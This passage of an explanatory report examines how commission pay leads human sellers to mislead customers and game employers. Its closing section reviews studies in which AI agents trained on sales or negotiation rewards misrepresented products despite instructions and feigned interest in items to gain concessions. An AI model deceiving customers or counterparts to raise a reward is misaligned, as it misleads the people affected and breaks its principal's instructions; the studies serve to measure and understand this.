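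The PPI case shows that misselling was not confined to one badly run bank, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The FSA looked at retail financial products in general and judged how the incentive schemes were designed and supervised. It didn't count how many customers were misled because of each scheme. Because 20 of the 22 firms had risky incentives, there were also only two left to compare them with. The £38.3 billion is compensation for bad sales whatever their cause, so it doesn't show how much of the harm would have occurred if salespeople had been paid a fixed salary.

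### Sending in trained customers

Scandals come to light through complaints, and a customer who doesn't know she received bad advice won't complain. Researchers can avoid this problem with an audit study, in which they train people to pose as customers and record what the seller recommends. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) used this method to test life insurance agents in India.

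IFMR LEAD (2011) describes three related randomised experiments. The first began with 299 visits in which the visitor told an insurance agent that they were interested in life insurance and asked what to buy. Agents tended to recommend unit-linked plans, which combine insurance with an investment and paid them much higher commissions than the alternatives.

Advice that looks bad to an economist can still suit a customer with unusual tastes. Anagol and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by looking at "strictly dominated" products, which leave the customer worse off than an available alternative whatever happens. Suppose a policy costs $100 a year for 20 years and pays $10,000 if the customer dies during that time, or $1,000 at the end if she doesn't. She could instead buy plain insurance with the same $10,000 payment for $30 a year and put the other $70 in a savings account. If she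 dies, her family receives the $10,000 plus her savings. If she lives, she has $1,400 even without interest. No reasonable preference about risk would lead her to choose the first policy. Yet the agents "overwhelmingly" recommended strictly dominated products that paid them well.

The agents also went along with what uninformed customers already believed, even when it was wrong. An agent who wants the sale is unlikely to correct a customer who is mistaken about what she needs, and leaving her mistaken can amount to misrepresentation. Customers who arrive with correct beliefs may do better, but they also need advice the least.

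During the study, a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one particular product. They began to recommend other products that also paid high commissions but weren't covered by the rule. Disclosure ought to help buyers discount biased advice, as the customers in Inderst and Ottaviani's model already do, but this rule left agents free to keep choosing products by commission.

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers and varied the portfolio each auditor presented. Some showed a portfolio built by chasing returns, which means buying whatever has recently gone up. This is a poor strategy for most people, but it gives advisers plenty of business. Others presented a large holding in a single company's stock, or a well-diversified set of index funds with very low fees. Advisers gain little from leaving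 either of these alone.

An honest and competent adviser would have talked the first client out of chasing returns and told the client with the index funds to change very little. Instead, the advisers encouraged the return-chasing and urged clients to move into actively managed funds with higher fees, even clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. On $100,000, moving from a fund that charges 0.1% a year to one that charges 1% costs the client an extra $900 a year. Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that made the adviser money.

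### Could culture, supervision or the choice of staff explain it?

Wells Fargo's head office set the targets for all its branches, but until 2013 California and Arizona had far more suspected simulated funding per employee than other states. This difference suggests that the targets alone did not cause the cheating.

Managers were part of the reason bankers misled customers. In Los Angeles, district managers dressed in costumes and formed two lines, and each manager below them had to run between the lines to a whiteboard and report a sales figure. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last to first in the bank's sales rankings within two years. Witnesses said she did this partly through sound management and partly through intense pressure, with several calls a day about results. They also said that she or her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell duplicate accounts that customers didn't need.

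But the sales ranking made Conboy's methods look successful. Tolstedt held her up as an example, and the bank sent other regional leaders to Arizona to learn from her. Managers' bonuses also depended partly on sales. The bank used the metric to decide which managers the others should copy, so culture and the metric are not really rival explanations in this case.

Sales pressure can also change a workforce without changing any individual, if honest sellers leave and the most productive ones become managers. Annual turnover in the branch-banking division was at least 30% from 2011 to 2015, and the bank often promoted people because they sold a lot. Becky Grimes, a branch manager in Texas for 14 years, left because she was no longer willing to push unwanted products or coach her team to do so.

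Schoar has described how this could happen across a whole market. If many customers know little about finance, less scrupulous advisers can attract them with exaggerated claims, and honest advisers may then struggle to compete.

Weak supervision made things worse. Tolstedt kept information from the board, and the bank's internal auditors repeatedly rated its controls as effective. Better supervision would probably have ended the misconduct years earlier, but weak supervision doesn't explain why employees did it. One manager opened 24 accounts for a teenage daughter, and would have had no reason to do so if the bank hadn't been counting accounts.

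The timing of misconduct allegations also suggests that sales targets were a cause, though less clearly than Wells Fargo's directors suggest. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, as the goals became harder to reach. They then fell to 958 by early 2016, after the bank had eased the goals, but it had also tightened its monitoring over those years. The peak came in the quarter when the newspaper stories appeared, and publicity may well have prompted more people to report misconduct. It is therefore unclear how much of the later fall was due to lower targets.

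A better comparison is between January and other months. From 2003 to 2012 the bank ran an annual campaign called "Jump into January", with higher daily targets. In every year from 2008, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than was usual that year. The branches, managers and most of the staff were the same as in December, so culture and selection can hardly explain the difference. Customers may have less to deposit after Christmas, and bankers sometimes held back December's accounts to count them in January. But regional leaders also saw the quality of new accounts decline during the campaign.

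The audit studies remove some of these doubts. They cover sellers who didn't work under Tolstedt or Conboy, so the peculiarities of one bank can't explain the results. The researchers also decided what each supposed customer would say or own, so agents didn't give different advice just because they happened to meet different kinds of people.

The findings also make incompetence a less likely explanation. An adviser who didn't understand investment should make some mistakes that reduce his own pay, but the advisers' mistakes tended to produce higher fees. The Indian agents' response to disclosure is even harder to attribute to ignorance, since they moved from one high-commission product to another when the rule changed.

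Some bad advice may still be sincere. An adviser may believe that active funds beat the market, and an insurer may train its agents most thoroughly in the products that pay the highest commissions, so the agents may believe those products are best. The customer gets the same bad advice either way, but ethics training is unlikely to help when advisers and agents already believe their advice is good.

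In both audit studies, the researchers randomised the customers but didn't change how the sellers were paid. People who are comfortable giving self-serving advice may be more likely to take commission jobs, and these results can't separate that from the effect of commission on a given person. Kishore, Rao and colleagues studied a change of pay in an existing sales force, but they didn't measure whether anyone misled a customer.

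To settle the question, a researcher would have to randomly assign similar sales agents to salary or commission, then send them people trained to pose as customers. Few employers would agree to that. The experiment is much easier with AI agents, because a developer can train identical copies of one model on different rewards and test them all with the same customers.

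## What did deal-based pay cost the companies that used it?

Besides misleading customers, people paid by the deal can cost their employer money. They may give needless discounts to meet a quota deadline, lend to borrowers who default, or sign up customers who cancel before the sale has covered its costs.

### Discounts at a software vendor

Larkin gives the clearest estimate of what such discounts cost. He studied a company that sold large software systems to businesses. Kwak, who used to work in that industry, summarises the data in *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014). The data cover nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was about $350,000, and the average discount was more than 30%.

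The vendor paid an accelerating commission, meaning the rate rose with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2007), a blog post about an earlier draft of Larkin's paper, describes a typical industry scale that starts at 2% for someone who sells $100,000 of software and reaches 25% at $8 million.

Suppose a simpler scale pays a salesperson 2% on the first $500,000 she sells in a quarter and 8% on everything above that, and she has two customers who will each spend $500,000. If one signs in June and the other in July, when a new quarter begins, she earns $10,000 on each deal. If both sign in June, she earns $10,000 on the first and $40,000 on the second.

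Suppose the second customer would rather wait until July and will sign in June only with a 20% discount. If the salesperson gives the discount, she earns $32,000 instead of $10,000. Her employer gets $100,000 less for the same software and pays her $22,000 more.

For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed one quarter earlier or later. A large difference gave the salesperson a strong incentive to close the deal in a particular quarter. He then estimated the extra discount associated with that incentive.

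Discounts at the end of a quarter have other possible causes. A reader of Kwak's article who reported 25 years in the industry thought the main one was pressure from executives chasing quarterly results, and said vendors had taught their customers to wait for the end of the quarter. But both of these affect the whole sales force, while the gain from closing in June instead of July depends on what each salesperson has already sold, so they can't easily explain why prices were lower in the quarters when a given salesperson earned more for closing a deal. Larkin's checks also ruled out deliberate discounting by the vendor for customers who were willing to pay less.

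The reader also said, more convincingly, that salespeople at his or her previous employers could seldom give more than 30% off without a manager's approval. If the same was true here, managers approved many of these discounts.

Larkin puts the loss at 6% to 8% of revenue, or $21,000 to $28,000 on a deal of average size. In the earlier draft, the loss was about 7% of revenue, roughly as much as the company paid in commissions. On those figures, the plan cost about twice the amount on the payroll. In the same draft, 75% of sales took place on the last day of the quarter.

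### Sales at the end of the fiscal year

One vendor with an unusually steep commission scale might not be typical. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for similar timing across manufacturing companies. Their fiscal years end in different months, so he could separate the effect of a company's year-end from the effects of Christmas and the summer holidays. If salespeople and executives have annual targets, a company whose fiscal year ends in June should have a rush of sales that month, even if its competitors' years end in December.

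Oyer found that, after allowing for calendar seasons, sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle. Prices also varied with the fiscal year. The pattern suggests that manipulating the timing of sales is common, but company accounts don't show who caused it. Some of the late rise may also come from people working harder near the deadline, which benefits the employer. Oyer's results therefore support Larkin's account of the behaviour more than they support his estimate of its cost.

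Salespeople can move a sale between periods without changing the price. They can hold back a finished deal until the next period (sandbagging) or persuade distributors to take more stock than they need (channel stuffing). *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) sorts such practices into eight types, based on interviews with people in several industries, and fake customers are among the worst.

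### Managers who kept weak salespeople

Sales managers usually have quotas too, which they meet through their teams' sales. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, Benson (2013) asked whether these quotas affect which salespeople managers keep. His data came from a company that sells online software for calculating sales pay, and covered 7,492 managers and 61,092 of their subordinates at 244 firms.

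A new salesperson typically needs six to twelve months to learn the product and build a list of likely buyers. Replacing a weak but experienced salesperson therefore lowers sales at first and raises them later. That may be good for the firm, but a manager who is just short of her annual quota in October has a reason to delay the replacement.

Benson looked at the weakest 25% of salespeople, adjusting for job and experience. He worked out whether each one's manager would reach her annual quota with and without that person's sales in the last three months of the year. Each month, 18.6% of these salespeople left when their manager would miss the quota either way, and 22.2% left when she would reach it either way. Only 5.6% left when she needed their sales to reach it.

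Benson estimates that 15% fewer weak salespeople left in the final quarter than would have left without the managers' quotas. In the first month of the new year, departures were higher among the salespeople whose managers had needed them to meet those quotas. He estimates that only about a fifth of the missing departures happened that month, and the rest never happened.

A firm-wide slump or hiring freeze could also affect departures, so Benson repeated the test with the quota of another manager under the same boss. After he excluded people whose own manager needed them, the other manager's quota made no significant difference.

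Managers also lowered their subordinates' quotas when doing so helped them meet their own. A salesperson who has no chance of reaching her target may stop trying, and a lower target gives her a reason to sell more before the year ends. But she also learns that poor results early in the year may get her an easier target. Benson attributes 13% of the reductions in the tenth and eleventh months of the year to managers who were close to their own quotas.

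He doesn't estimate how much any of this cost the companies. A weak salesperson still sells something, and some of those who stayed may have improved. The study is useful because it covers many firms and shows that a quota can distort the decisions of the people who supervise salespeople.

### A bank that paid loan officers by volume

One of the largest US commercial banks paid its small-business loan officers in New England a fixed salary until January 2005, when it moved about half of them to pay based on volume. It made the change because its competitors already paid that way and it wanted its officers to seek out new borrowers. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) compared the two groups using more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005.

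The bank still ran two personnel systems after a merger, and it tried the new pay on everyone in one of them rather than choosing officers at random. But Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the two groups in 2004 in the applications they received or the loans they made. They also compared each officer with that officer's own record from the year before.

The officers on the new plan received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how quickly they made decisions. Reviewers checked the quality of loans after approval, and an officer whose unsatisfactory approvals exceeded 5% of the total lost the bonus.

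The number and quality of applications hardly changed, so the bank didn't get the new borrowers it wanted. Instead, the officers approved more of the people who were already applying. They approved 59% of applications, compared with between 44% and 51% for officers on salary. They made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. They approved more money than the applicant had asked for in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% for salaried officers.

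About 5.2% of these loans were at least 90 days overdue within a year, compared with 4.2% of the others. For every 100 loans that salaried officers would have made, about four of which would have defaulted, these officers made 131, and nearly seven defaulted. If the first 100 were as safe as before, the additional 31 defaulted at a rate of about 8.4%, twice the old rate. The true rate for the additional borrowers is probably lower, because the larger loans also contributed to defaults.

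On paper, the extra loans looked as good as the rest, with similar credit scores and interest rates. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers ignored other information, especially what they learned in the long interview with each applicant. Suppose a restaurant owner has a good credit score but can't explain how he will replace his largest customer. A salaried officer might turn him down, but an officer on the new plan had a reason to rely on the score. The data show that officers on the new plan gave more weight to credit scores and less to their own risk ratings.

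The default model also failed for loans larger than those in the old records it was fitted to. It had predicted defaults well before, and it still did for loans of ordinary size. Baker's theory points to this weakness in past records, since officers had no motive to inflate the loan amount before 2005.

The bank's risk department tracked defaults every month. Early in 2006 it recommended ending the plan, and the bank put everyone back on salary. The bank had kept all the loans on its own books, so it bore the losses itself. Agarwal and Ben-David report a similar result from Cole, Kanz and Klapper, who varied the pay of loan officers in India and found that rewarding volume led to more approvals and worse loans.

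A higher default rate doesn't prove that the bank lost money overall, because about 95% of the loans were still in good standing and earning interest after a year. But these were five-year loans, and some will have failed later.

### Early cancellation of life insurance

The most useful figures on churn come from Australian life insurance. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the industry's conduct, surveyed 12 insurers for its *Review of retail life insurance advice* (2014). Most advisers selling these insurers' policies received an upfront commission of 100% to 130% of the first year's premium, then about 10% of each later premium. A few chose a level commission of about 30% every year, and others chose a hybrid of about 70% in the first year and 20% after that.

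On a policy that costs $2,000 a year, an adviser on a 110% upfront commission earns $2,200 when she sells it and $200 when the customer renews. If she instead moves the customer to a similar policy from another insurer in the second year, she earns $2,200 again. The first insurer has then collected $2,000 in premiums and paid $2,200 in commission, before any claims or other costs. An adviser on a level commission earns $600 in the second year whether the customer renews or switches, so she gains nothing by moving the customer.

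Insurers knew about this risk and took back some or all of the commission if a policy lapsed within 12 months. ASIC asked how many policies lapsed in each year, excluding those that ended in a claim or at an age limit. The usual policy had a premium that rose with the customer's age. Under upfront commissions, about 7% of these policies lapsed in the first year and 14% in the second, once the clawback had expired. Under level commissions, the rate rose only from just over 8% to just over 10%.

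The premium first rises when the clawback ends, and the increase may drive people to cancel. But lapses also jumped after the first year on policies whose premium didn't rise with age, so price can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison between types of commission is weaker evidence, because advisers usually chose their own. An adviser who planned to move her customers often would choose upfront commissions. The results for hybrid commissions also fit the theory only at first. Lapses under them went from about 5% to 10% in the second year, then dipped, and later rose to the same level as under upfront commissions.

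*Retail lapse rates*, an article by the consultancy NMG, disputes the popular view that lapses rose from 12% in 2008 to 15% in 2014 because advisers moved customers to earn commission. NMG found no evidence of this in its own data, though it accepts that the practice exists "at the margins". ASIC's survey is consistent with part of this argument, because the mix of commissions barely changed between 2011 and 2013 and so can't easily explain why lapses were rising. Commission could still explain why lapses were higher under one type of commission than another.

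Upfront commissions also reward advisers for selling customers more insurance than they can afford. In one file ASIC read, a 50-year-old woman on $56,800 a year wanted to spend less of her own cash on life cover. The adviser recommended policies that raised her total premium from $1,676 to $10,772 a year, and the commission was $11,849. ASIC judged that the advice broke the law in 45% of the files from advisers on upfront commissions, compared with 7% of the others. It had chosen advisers who sold a lot of insurance, so these rates may not apply to the whole industry.

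Customers who bought over the phone or online, without personal advice, cancelled even more often. According to ASIC's *The sale of direct life insurance* (2018), they cancelled 18% of policies during the initial period when they could do so for free. Of the remaining policies, 27% lapsed within a year and 47% within three years, so about 43 of every 100 policies sold were still running after three years.

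ASIC staff listened to recordings of sales calls for policies that had ended badly. In 63% of the calls where the policy later lapsed, they heard conduct that seemed to have contributed, such as pressure to buy or a poor explanation of future costs. With one exception, the firms whose pay plans created the strongest conflicts of interest were the ones whose staff pressed customers to buy. But ASIC staff had no comparison group of calls that led to lasting policies, where they might have heard some of the same conduct.

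The lapse rate on directly sold death cover has since fallen from 14.1% to 12.1%, according to a 2025 letter from ASIC to insurers. The government limited commissions over that period, but selling practices were also changing.

The evidence on churn is weaker than the evidence on discounts and defaults. Larkin could calculate what each deal would have earned the salesperson in a different quarter, and the bank changed pay for only one of its two groups of officers. ASIC had neither kind of comparison, so its figures make it likely that upfront commissions increase churn but can't show by how much.

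### What companies would give up

Abolishing commissions may reduce sales as well as gaming. Kishore, Rao and colleagues studied a pharmaceutical company that sold more once it paid a commission on every sale above a low quota. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) studied small shop teams that earned both a bonus and an accelerating commission. They found that the teams responded to a bonus within reach much as standard economic models of work predict.

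*One Size Does Not Fit All When Motivating a Sales Force*, from the Darden School of Business, reports that the researcher Steenburgh advises against capping commissions because a cap encourages star salespeople to stop once they have met their targets. Managers who spoke to Benson said that quotas make clear what level of sales is acceptable and push people to work harder. Even at the bank, officers on the new plan reached decisions about three days sooner, and fewer approved applicants withdrew.

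Larkin's estimate leaves out any such benefit. To make up for a 7% loss of revenue, the accelerating scale would have to get the software vendor's salespeople to sell about 7.5% more than they would have under a plan that gave them no reason to shift deals. That is possible. According to Kwak, Larkin suggested that these plans attract overconfident salespeople, who work harder than they should because they overestimate their chances of reaching the top rates. Managers told Larkin that they needed the plans to keep their "superstars".

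Kwak guesses that switching to the constant rate Holmström recommends would have cost the vendor more than it saved, because experienced salespeople would suspect that any new plan was a pay cut, and some would resign.

A company may also find it hard to change alone. When one insurer reduces its upfront commission, advisers can send their customers to another that hasn't. ASIC concluded that the industry would have to act together.

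However, stronger incentives don't always raise sales. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) reports an experiment with 294 car dealerships, in which some, chosen at random, received their sales bonus in advance and had to return it if they missed the target. The change appears to have done substantial harm, although the estimate is imprecise, and one reason may be that it gave dealers more to gain from gaming the scheme. Behavioural economists had expected the fear of losing the money to increase sales.

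### The sizes side by side

| Study | Main result | What it could not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Larkin | Badly timed discounts cost one software vendor 6% to 8% of revenue | Extra effort that the pay plan may have produced |
| Oyer | Manufacturers' sales rose at the end of the fiscal year and fell at the start of the next | Who caused the pattern, and what it cost |
| Benson | 15% fewer weak salespeople left in the final quarter | The money lost by keeping them, and the benefits of quotas |
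| Agarwal and Ben-David | 31% more loans, 15% larger on average, with 5.2% in default instead of 4.2% | Defaults after the first year |
| ASIC, advised sales | 14% of policies lapsed in the second year under upfront commissions, and about 10% under level ones | Whether the commission caused the difference |
| ASIC, direct sales | 47% of policies that outlasted the initial period lapsed within three years | How many would have lapsed if the sellers had been on salary |

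Only Larkin's result is a share of revenue, so the table can't rank the losses. The losses also differ in how easily an employer can notice them. The bank ended its plan after a year because its risk department could see the defaults. A software vendor's accounts record the price a customer paid in June, but not the higher price she would have paid in July.

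## What do AI agents learn when trained to win sales or negotiations?

In October 2025, El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on a sales score and compared them with the originals. Their abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the paper's tables support a weaker claim.

### Pitches for simulated customers

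The products were electronics from Amazon listings, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model had instructions to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description", so any misrepresentation violated those instructions.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the 20 customers. Each customer read two pitches and had to buy one of the two products, so the experiment can't show whether a better pitch wins over people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The customers saw only the pitches, not the original descriptions, so they were unlikely to notice if a model invented a feature.

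El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on whichever of its two pitches most customers chose, along with the reasoning it wrote before that pitch. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. If customers keep saying they like to know what a product is made of, the model can learn to name a material.

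Something like this seems to have happened with a Garmin watch case. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it promised "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone.

El and Zou used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to judge whether each pitch was a misrepresentation. Their question, with wording taken from American consumer law, was whether the text recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. This wording is awkward for a watch case, because a pitch with an invented material is itself deceptive but doesn't recommend deception. Still, in a check of 20 pitches, GPT-4o flagged eight of the ten that people had labelled as misrepresentation, and none of the others.

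### What the headline figures compare

The "6.3% increase in sales" is the number of percentage points by which a trained model beat an even split with its untrained original, not a count of extra sales. El and Zou had customers choose between the two models' pitches. Equally good models would each win 50% of the choices, and Llama won 56.26% after rejection fine-tuning.

The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation occurred in a different model, the Llama trained with text feedback, which won 55.93% of choices. In the version that won 56.26%, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Both rises are relative to a low starting rate. The judge flagged 2.28% of the untrained Llama's pitches and 2.60% of the text-feedback version's, or about 23 and 27 pitches out of 1,024 each.

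El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with customers described by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by a biography.

| Customers | Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
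| Biographies | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.24% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

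Differences this small could easily be noise. Each percentage is an average over three runs of the judge. In the first run, the judge flagged 18 pitches from the untrained Llama and 28 from the version behind the 14.0% figure. In both other runs, it flagged 26 from each model, so the whole rise comes from the first run. The study reports a spread of 4.2% for this result, but that covers only the variation in the trained model's score. The untrained model's score varied by almost 20%.

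The table contains another sign of noise. The untrained Qwen scored 0.91% in one half of the experiment and 1.17% in the other, a relative difference of 29%, even though the customers can't affect an untrained model.

The results with the first set of customers show little sign of the bargain in the paper's title, in which a model gains sales by giving up honesty. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen misrepresented products more often in all three runs but won almost no extra customers. Llama won many extra customers with little clear change in its honesty. El and Zou do report strong correlations between success and bad behaviour in eight of ten cases across their experiments, but each correlation is based on only three versions of a model.

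The best evidence comes from the second set of customers. After text feedback, Llama won 57.1% of choices, and the judge flagged 33, 36 and 41 of its pitches in the three runs, compared with 22, 24 and 29 for the original. The trained model's lowest count is above the untrained model's highest. All eight averages in the table also rose, which would be unlikely if training made no difference, although the comparisons aren't fully independent because each untrained score appears in two of them.

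The study is therefore evidence that training small models on customers' choices made them misrepresent products somewhat more often, despite instructions not to. It doesn't establish how much honesty a model loses for a given gain in sales. El and Zou presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and the abstract there includes the same 6.3% and 14.0% figures.

Outside sales, training a model for popularity doesn't always make it less accurate. El and Zou used the same methods to train the models to write social media posts about news articles, with simulated users choosing which post to like. Both models won more likes after text feedback. The share of posts with figures that weren't in the article rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

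### How far one round of training can go

El and Zou trained each model for one pass over the products, with two pitches to choose from for each product. A calculation shows why this could produce only a modest change, even if customers strongly preferred false claims.

Suppose a share s of the model's pitches misrepresent the product. When a misrepresenting pitch meets an honest one, it wins with probability p. The share of misrepresenting pitches among the winners is then

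s² + 2s(1 − s)p

When s is small, this is roughly 2ps. The share stays the same if customers are indifferent (p = 1/2) and about doubles if they always choose the false pitch (p = 1). A model that learned to copy the winners exactly could therefore go from 2.28% to at most about 4.5% in one round. A rise of 14% corresponds to a false pitch that wins 57% of the time.

The effect would compound over repeated rounds. If false pitches kept winning 57% of the time, they would grow from 2.28% to half of all pitches in about 28 rounds, but the 14% figure is too uncertain to treat this as a forecast. Doubling is not a firm limit on growth in one round, since the share of Qwen's posts with invented figures nearly tripled.

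El and Zou point out that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims. If customers caught false pitches often enough, p would fall below one half, and the same training would make misrepresentation rarer. A shopper can often tell that a case doesn't fit a phone she already owns, but she is much less likely to know whether a delivery date is realistic.

### Bots that feigned interest

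A sales pitch is a single message, but in a negotiation the other side replies, and an agent can also mislead them about its own preferences. Researchers saw this well before current language models. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained bots to divide a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own point values for the items and couldn't see the other side's.

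The bots first learned to imitate negotiations between people. Further training rewarded them for the points they earned. Some of them began to feign interest in items that earned them no points, so that they could concede them later. For example, a bot that earned points only for balls could ask for the hats as well, then offer to give up the hats in return for the balls. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The reward depended only on the final division of the items, so feigning interest increased a bot's reward whenever it led to a better division for that bot.

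### Rewarding the price as well as the deal

Scoring a bot on its share of a deal was already better than counting agreements. Recent studies measure that share in money. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer to haggle over Amazon products. The buyer and seller started as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the researchers trained only the buyer.

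The buyer's budget and the seller's cost are their reservation prices, and each side knows only its own. They have six rounds to agree. Each message contains a hidden plan, a line of conversation and a formal action, such as an offer of $35. A program calculates the reward from the formal actions, so nobody has to judge the conversation. It also prevents the seller from selling below cost.

If they reach a deal, the buyer's reward is

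R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

The reward is the buyer's surplus divided by the gap between the two reservation prices. Dividing by the gap puts a cheap book and an expensive Christmas tree on the same scale. The program limits the result to between −1 and 1, and the reward is 0 if there is no deal.

Suppose the buyer has a budget of $50 and the seller's cost is $30. They have $20 to divide. A price of $35 saves the buyer $15, so the reward is 15/20, or 0.75. If the buyer pays the full $50, the reward is 0, the same as for walking away.

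Now suppose the budget is still $50 but the seller's cost is $60, so no price suits both sides. If the buyer agrees to pay $60 anyway, the reward is −10/10, or −1. A deal-closure metric would count this purchase as a success, though the buyer's principal has paid $10 over budget. The surplus reward makes leaving without a deal the best move. The program also ends the negotiation with a reward of −1 as soon as the buyer offers more than its budget.

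### How the buyer's tactics changed

In each round of training, the buyer negotiated eight times for each of 64 products. Over 60 rounds, or about 31,000 negotiations, Liu and colleagues saw the buyer go through four phases.

At first the buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds it learned to open much lower, and the prices it paid fell. By about round 20 its offers were so low that the seller refused them, conversations dragged on, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the share recovered. From round 30 to round 60 it lowered its offers again but still closed a deal in about 90% of negotiations. The conversations also became longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion.

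They tested the trained buyer on 128 products it hadn't seen in training, against the same kind of seller. It closed 92.0% of negotiations and earned an average reward of 0.766. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model from OpenAI, closed 91.8% in its high-reasoning setting but earned only 0.402. The two buyers were nearly equal in deals closed, but the trained buyer captured nearly twice as much of the available savings.

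The untrained Qwen earned 0.013 with the same instruction to pay as little as possible, so the improvement came from training. Training also reduced how often the buyer offered more than its budget, from about one negotiation in ten to one in a thousand.

To test whether the trained buyer had only learned the weaknesses of the seller it trained against, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play the seller instead. The buyer's reward fell to 0.408, so some of its skill was probably specific to the old seller. It still earned a higher reward than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer (0.182), but it closed fewer deals (75.0%, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4).

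Suppose there are 100 negotiations, each with $20 between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost. At these rates, the trained buyer would save its principal about $816, compared with $364 for GPT-5.4. But buyers and sellers together would gain less, because they share the $20 only when they agree. The trained buyer's 75 deals would be worth $1,500 to both sides combined, while GPT-5.4's 91.4 deals would be worth $1,828. Because the reward counts only the buyer's gain, it gives the buyer a reason to risk losing deals that would have benefited both sides.

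The buyer also faced sellers instructed to beg desperately for a higher price. Its reward was 0.695, compared with 0.380 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's reward was only slightly lower than against an ordinary seller, which makes it doubtful that it showed the "artificial empathy" Liu and colleagues attribute to the general models. The trained buyer's reward fell by more, and its advantage came mainly from haggling harder with every seller.

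### Sellers that close fewer deals and earn more

The same group then trained sellers in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026). The seller had one product and three possible buyers, each in a separate conversation. It could send only seven messages in total, so it had to decide whom to pursue. The buyers were copies of the trained buyer from the earlier study. The seller's reward was the share of the gap between its cost and the list price that it captured.

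Early in training, the seller often offered to sell below cost, which earned a reward of −1. It stopped doing this within about 12 steps. Over the next 18 steps, its share of successful negotiations rose from about 46% to 62%, but most of the deals were at prices barely above cost. It learned only later to find the buyer with the largest budget and hold out for a good price. A reward based on the number of deals would not have pushed the seller beyond the middle stage, when it was closing more deals for almost no profit.

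Haggling harder doesn't always mean closing fewer deals. Against the kind of buyers it had trained with, the fully trained seller closed more deals and earned more than every other model. It closed 82.8% of negotiations and earned 0.580, compared with 68.0% and 0.123 for GPT-5.1. But in a market with five less familiar buyers, nearly all of the general models closed more deals than the trained seller and earned less.

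*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) shows the conflict between the two scores more clearly. The seller had three similar products and three buyers, each of whom would buy at most one, so each sale used up a customer as well as a product.

One of their examples involves three video recorders. The first costs the seller $55.99, and Buyer 1 would pay up to $147.60 for it. The cheapest costs the seller $42.07, and Buyer 1 would pay up to $45.66 for it. Selling Buyer 1 the cheapest recorder could earn the seller at most $3.59, and the seller would lose the chance to earn up to $91.61 by selling that buyer the first one. Either sale adds one to the count of deals.

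In the published transcript, all three buyers began by bidding for the cheapest recorder. The trained seller turned down Buyer 1's bid, which was below cost, and offered the two more expensive recorders instead. Buyer 1 offered $140 for the first of these and the seller accepted, for a margin of $84.01. Buyer 1 would have paid a little more, but the deal was still far better for the seller than any sale of the cheapest recorder.

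GPT-5.4 sold 78.1% of the products, the largest share, but ranked seventh out of ten models on reward. The trained seller sold the smallest share and earned the highest reward. Its reward was only slightly higher than the best general model's (0.407 to 0.379), but the gap widened when Liu and colleagues changed the number of buyers, the products or the pattern of demand.

| Test | Model with the highest deal rate | Its deal rate and reward | Trained agent's deal rate and reward |
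|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer facing a GPT-5.4 seller | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.6%, 0.122 | 75.0%, 0.408 |
| Seller with one product and five buyers | Kimi-K2.6 | 96.0%, 0.300 | 70.7%, 0.540 |
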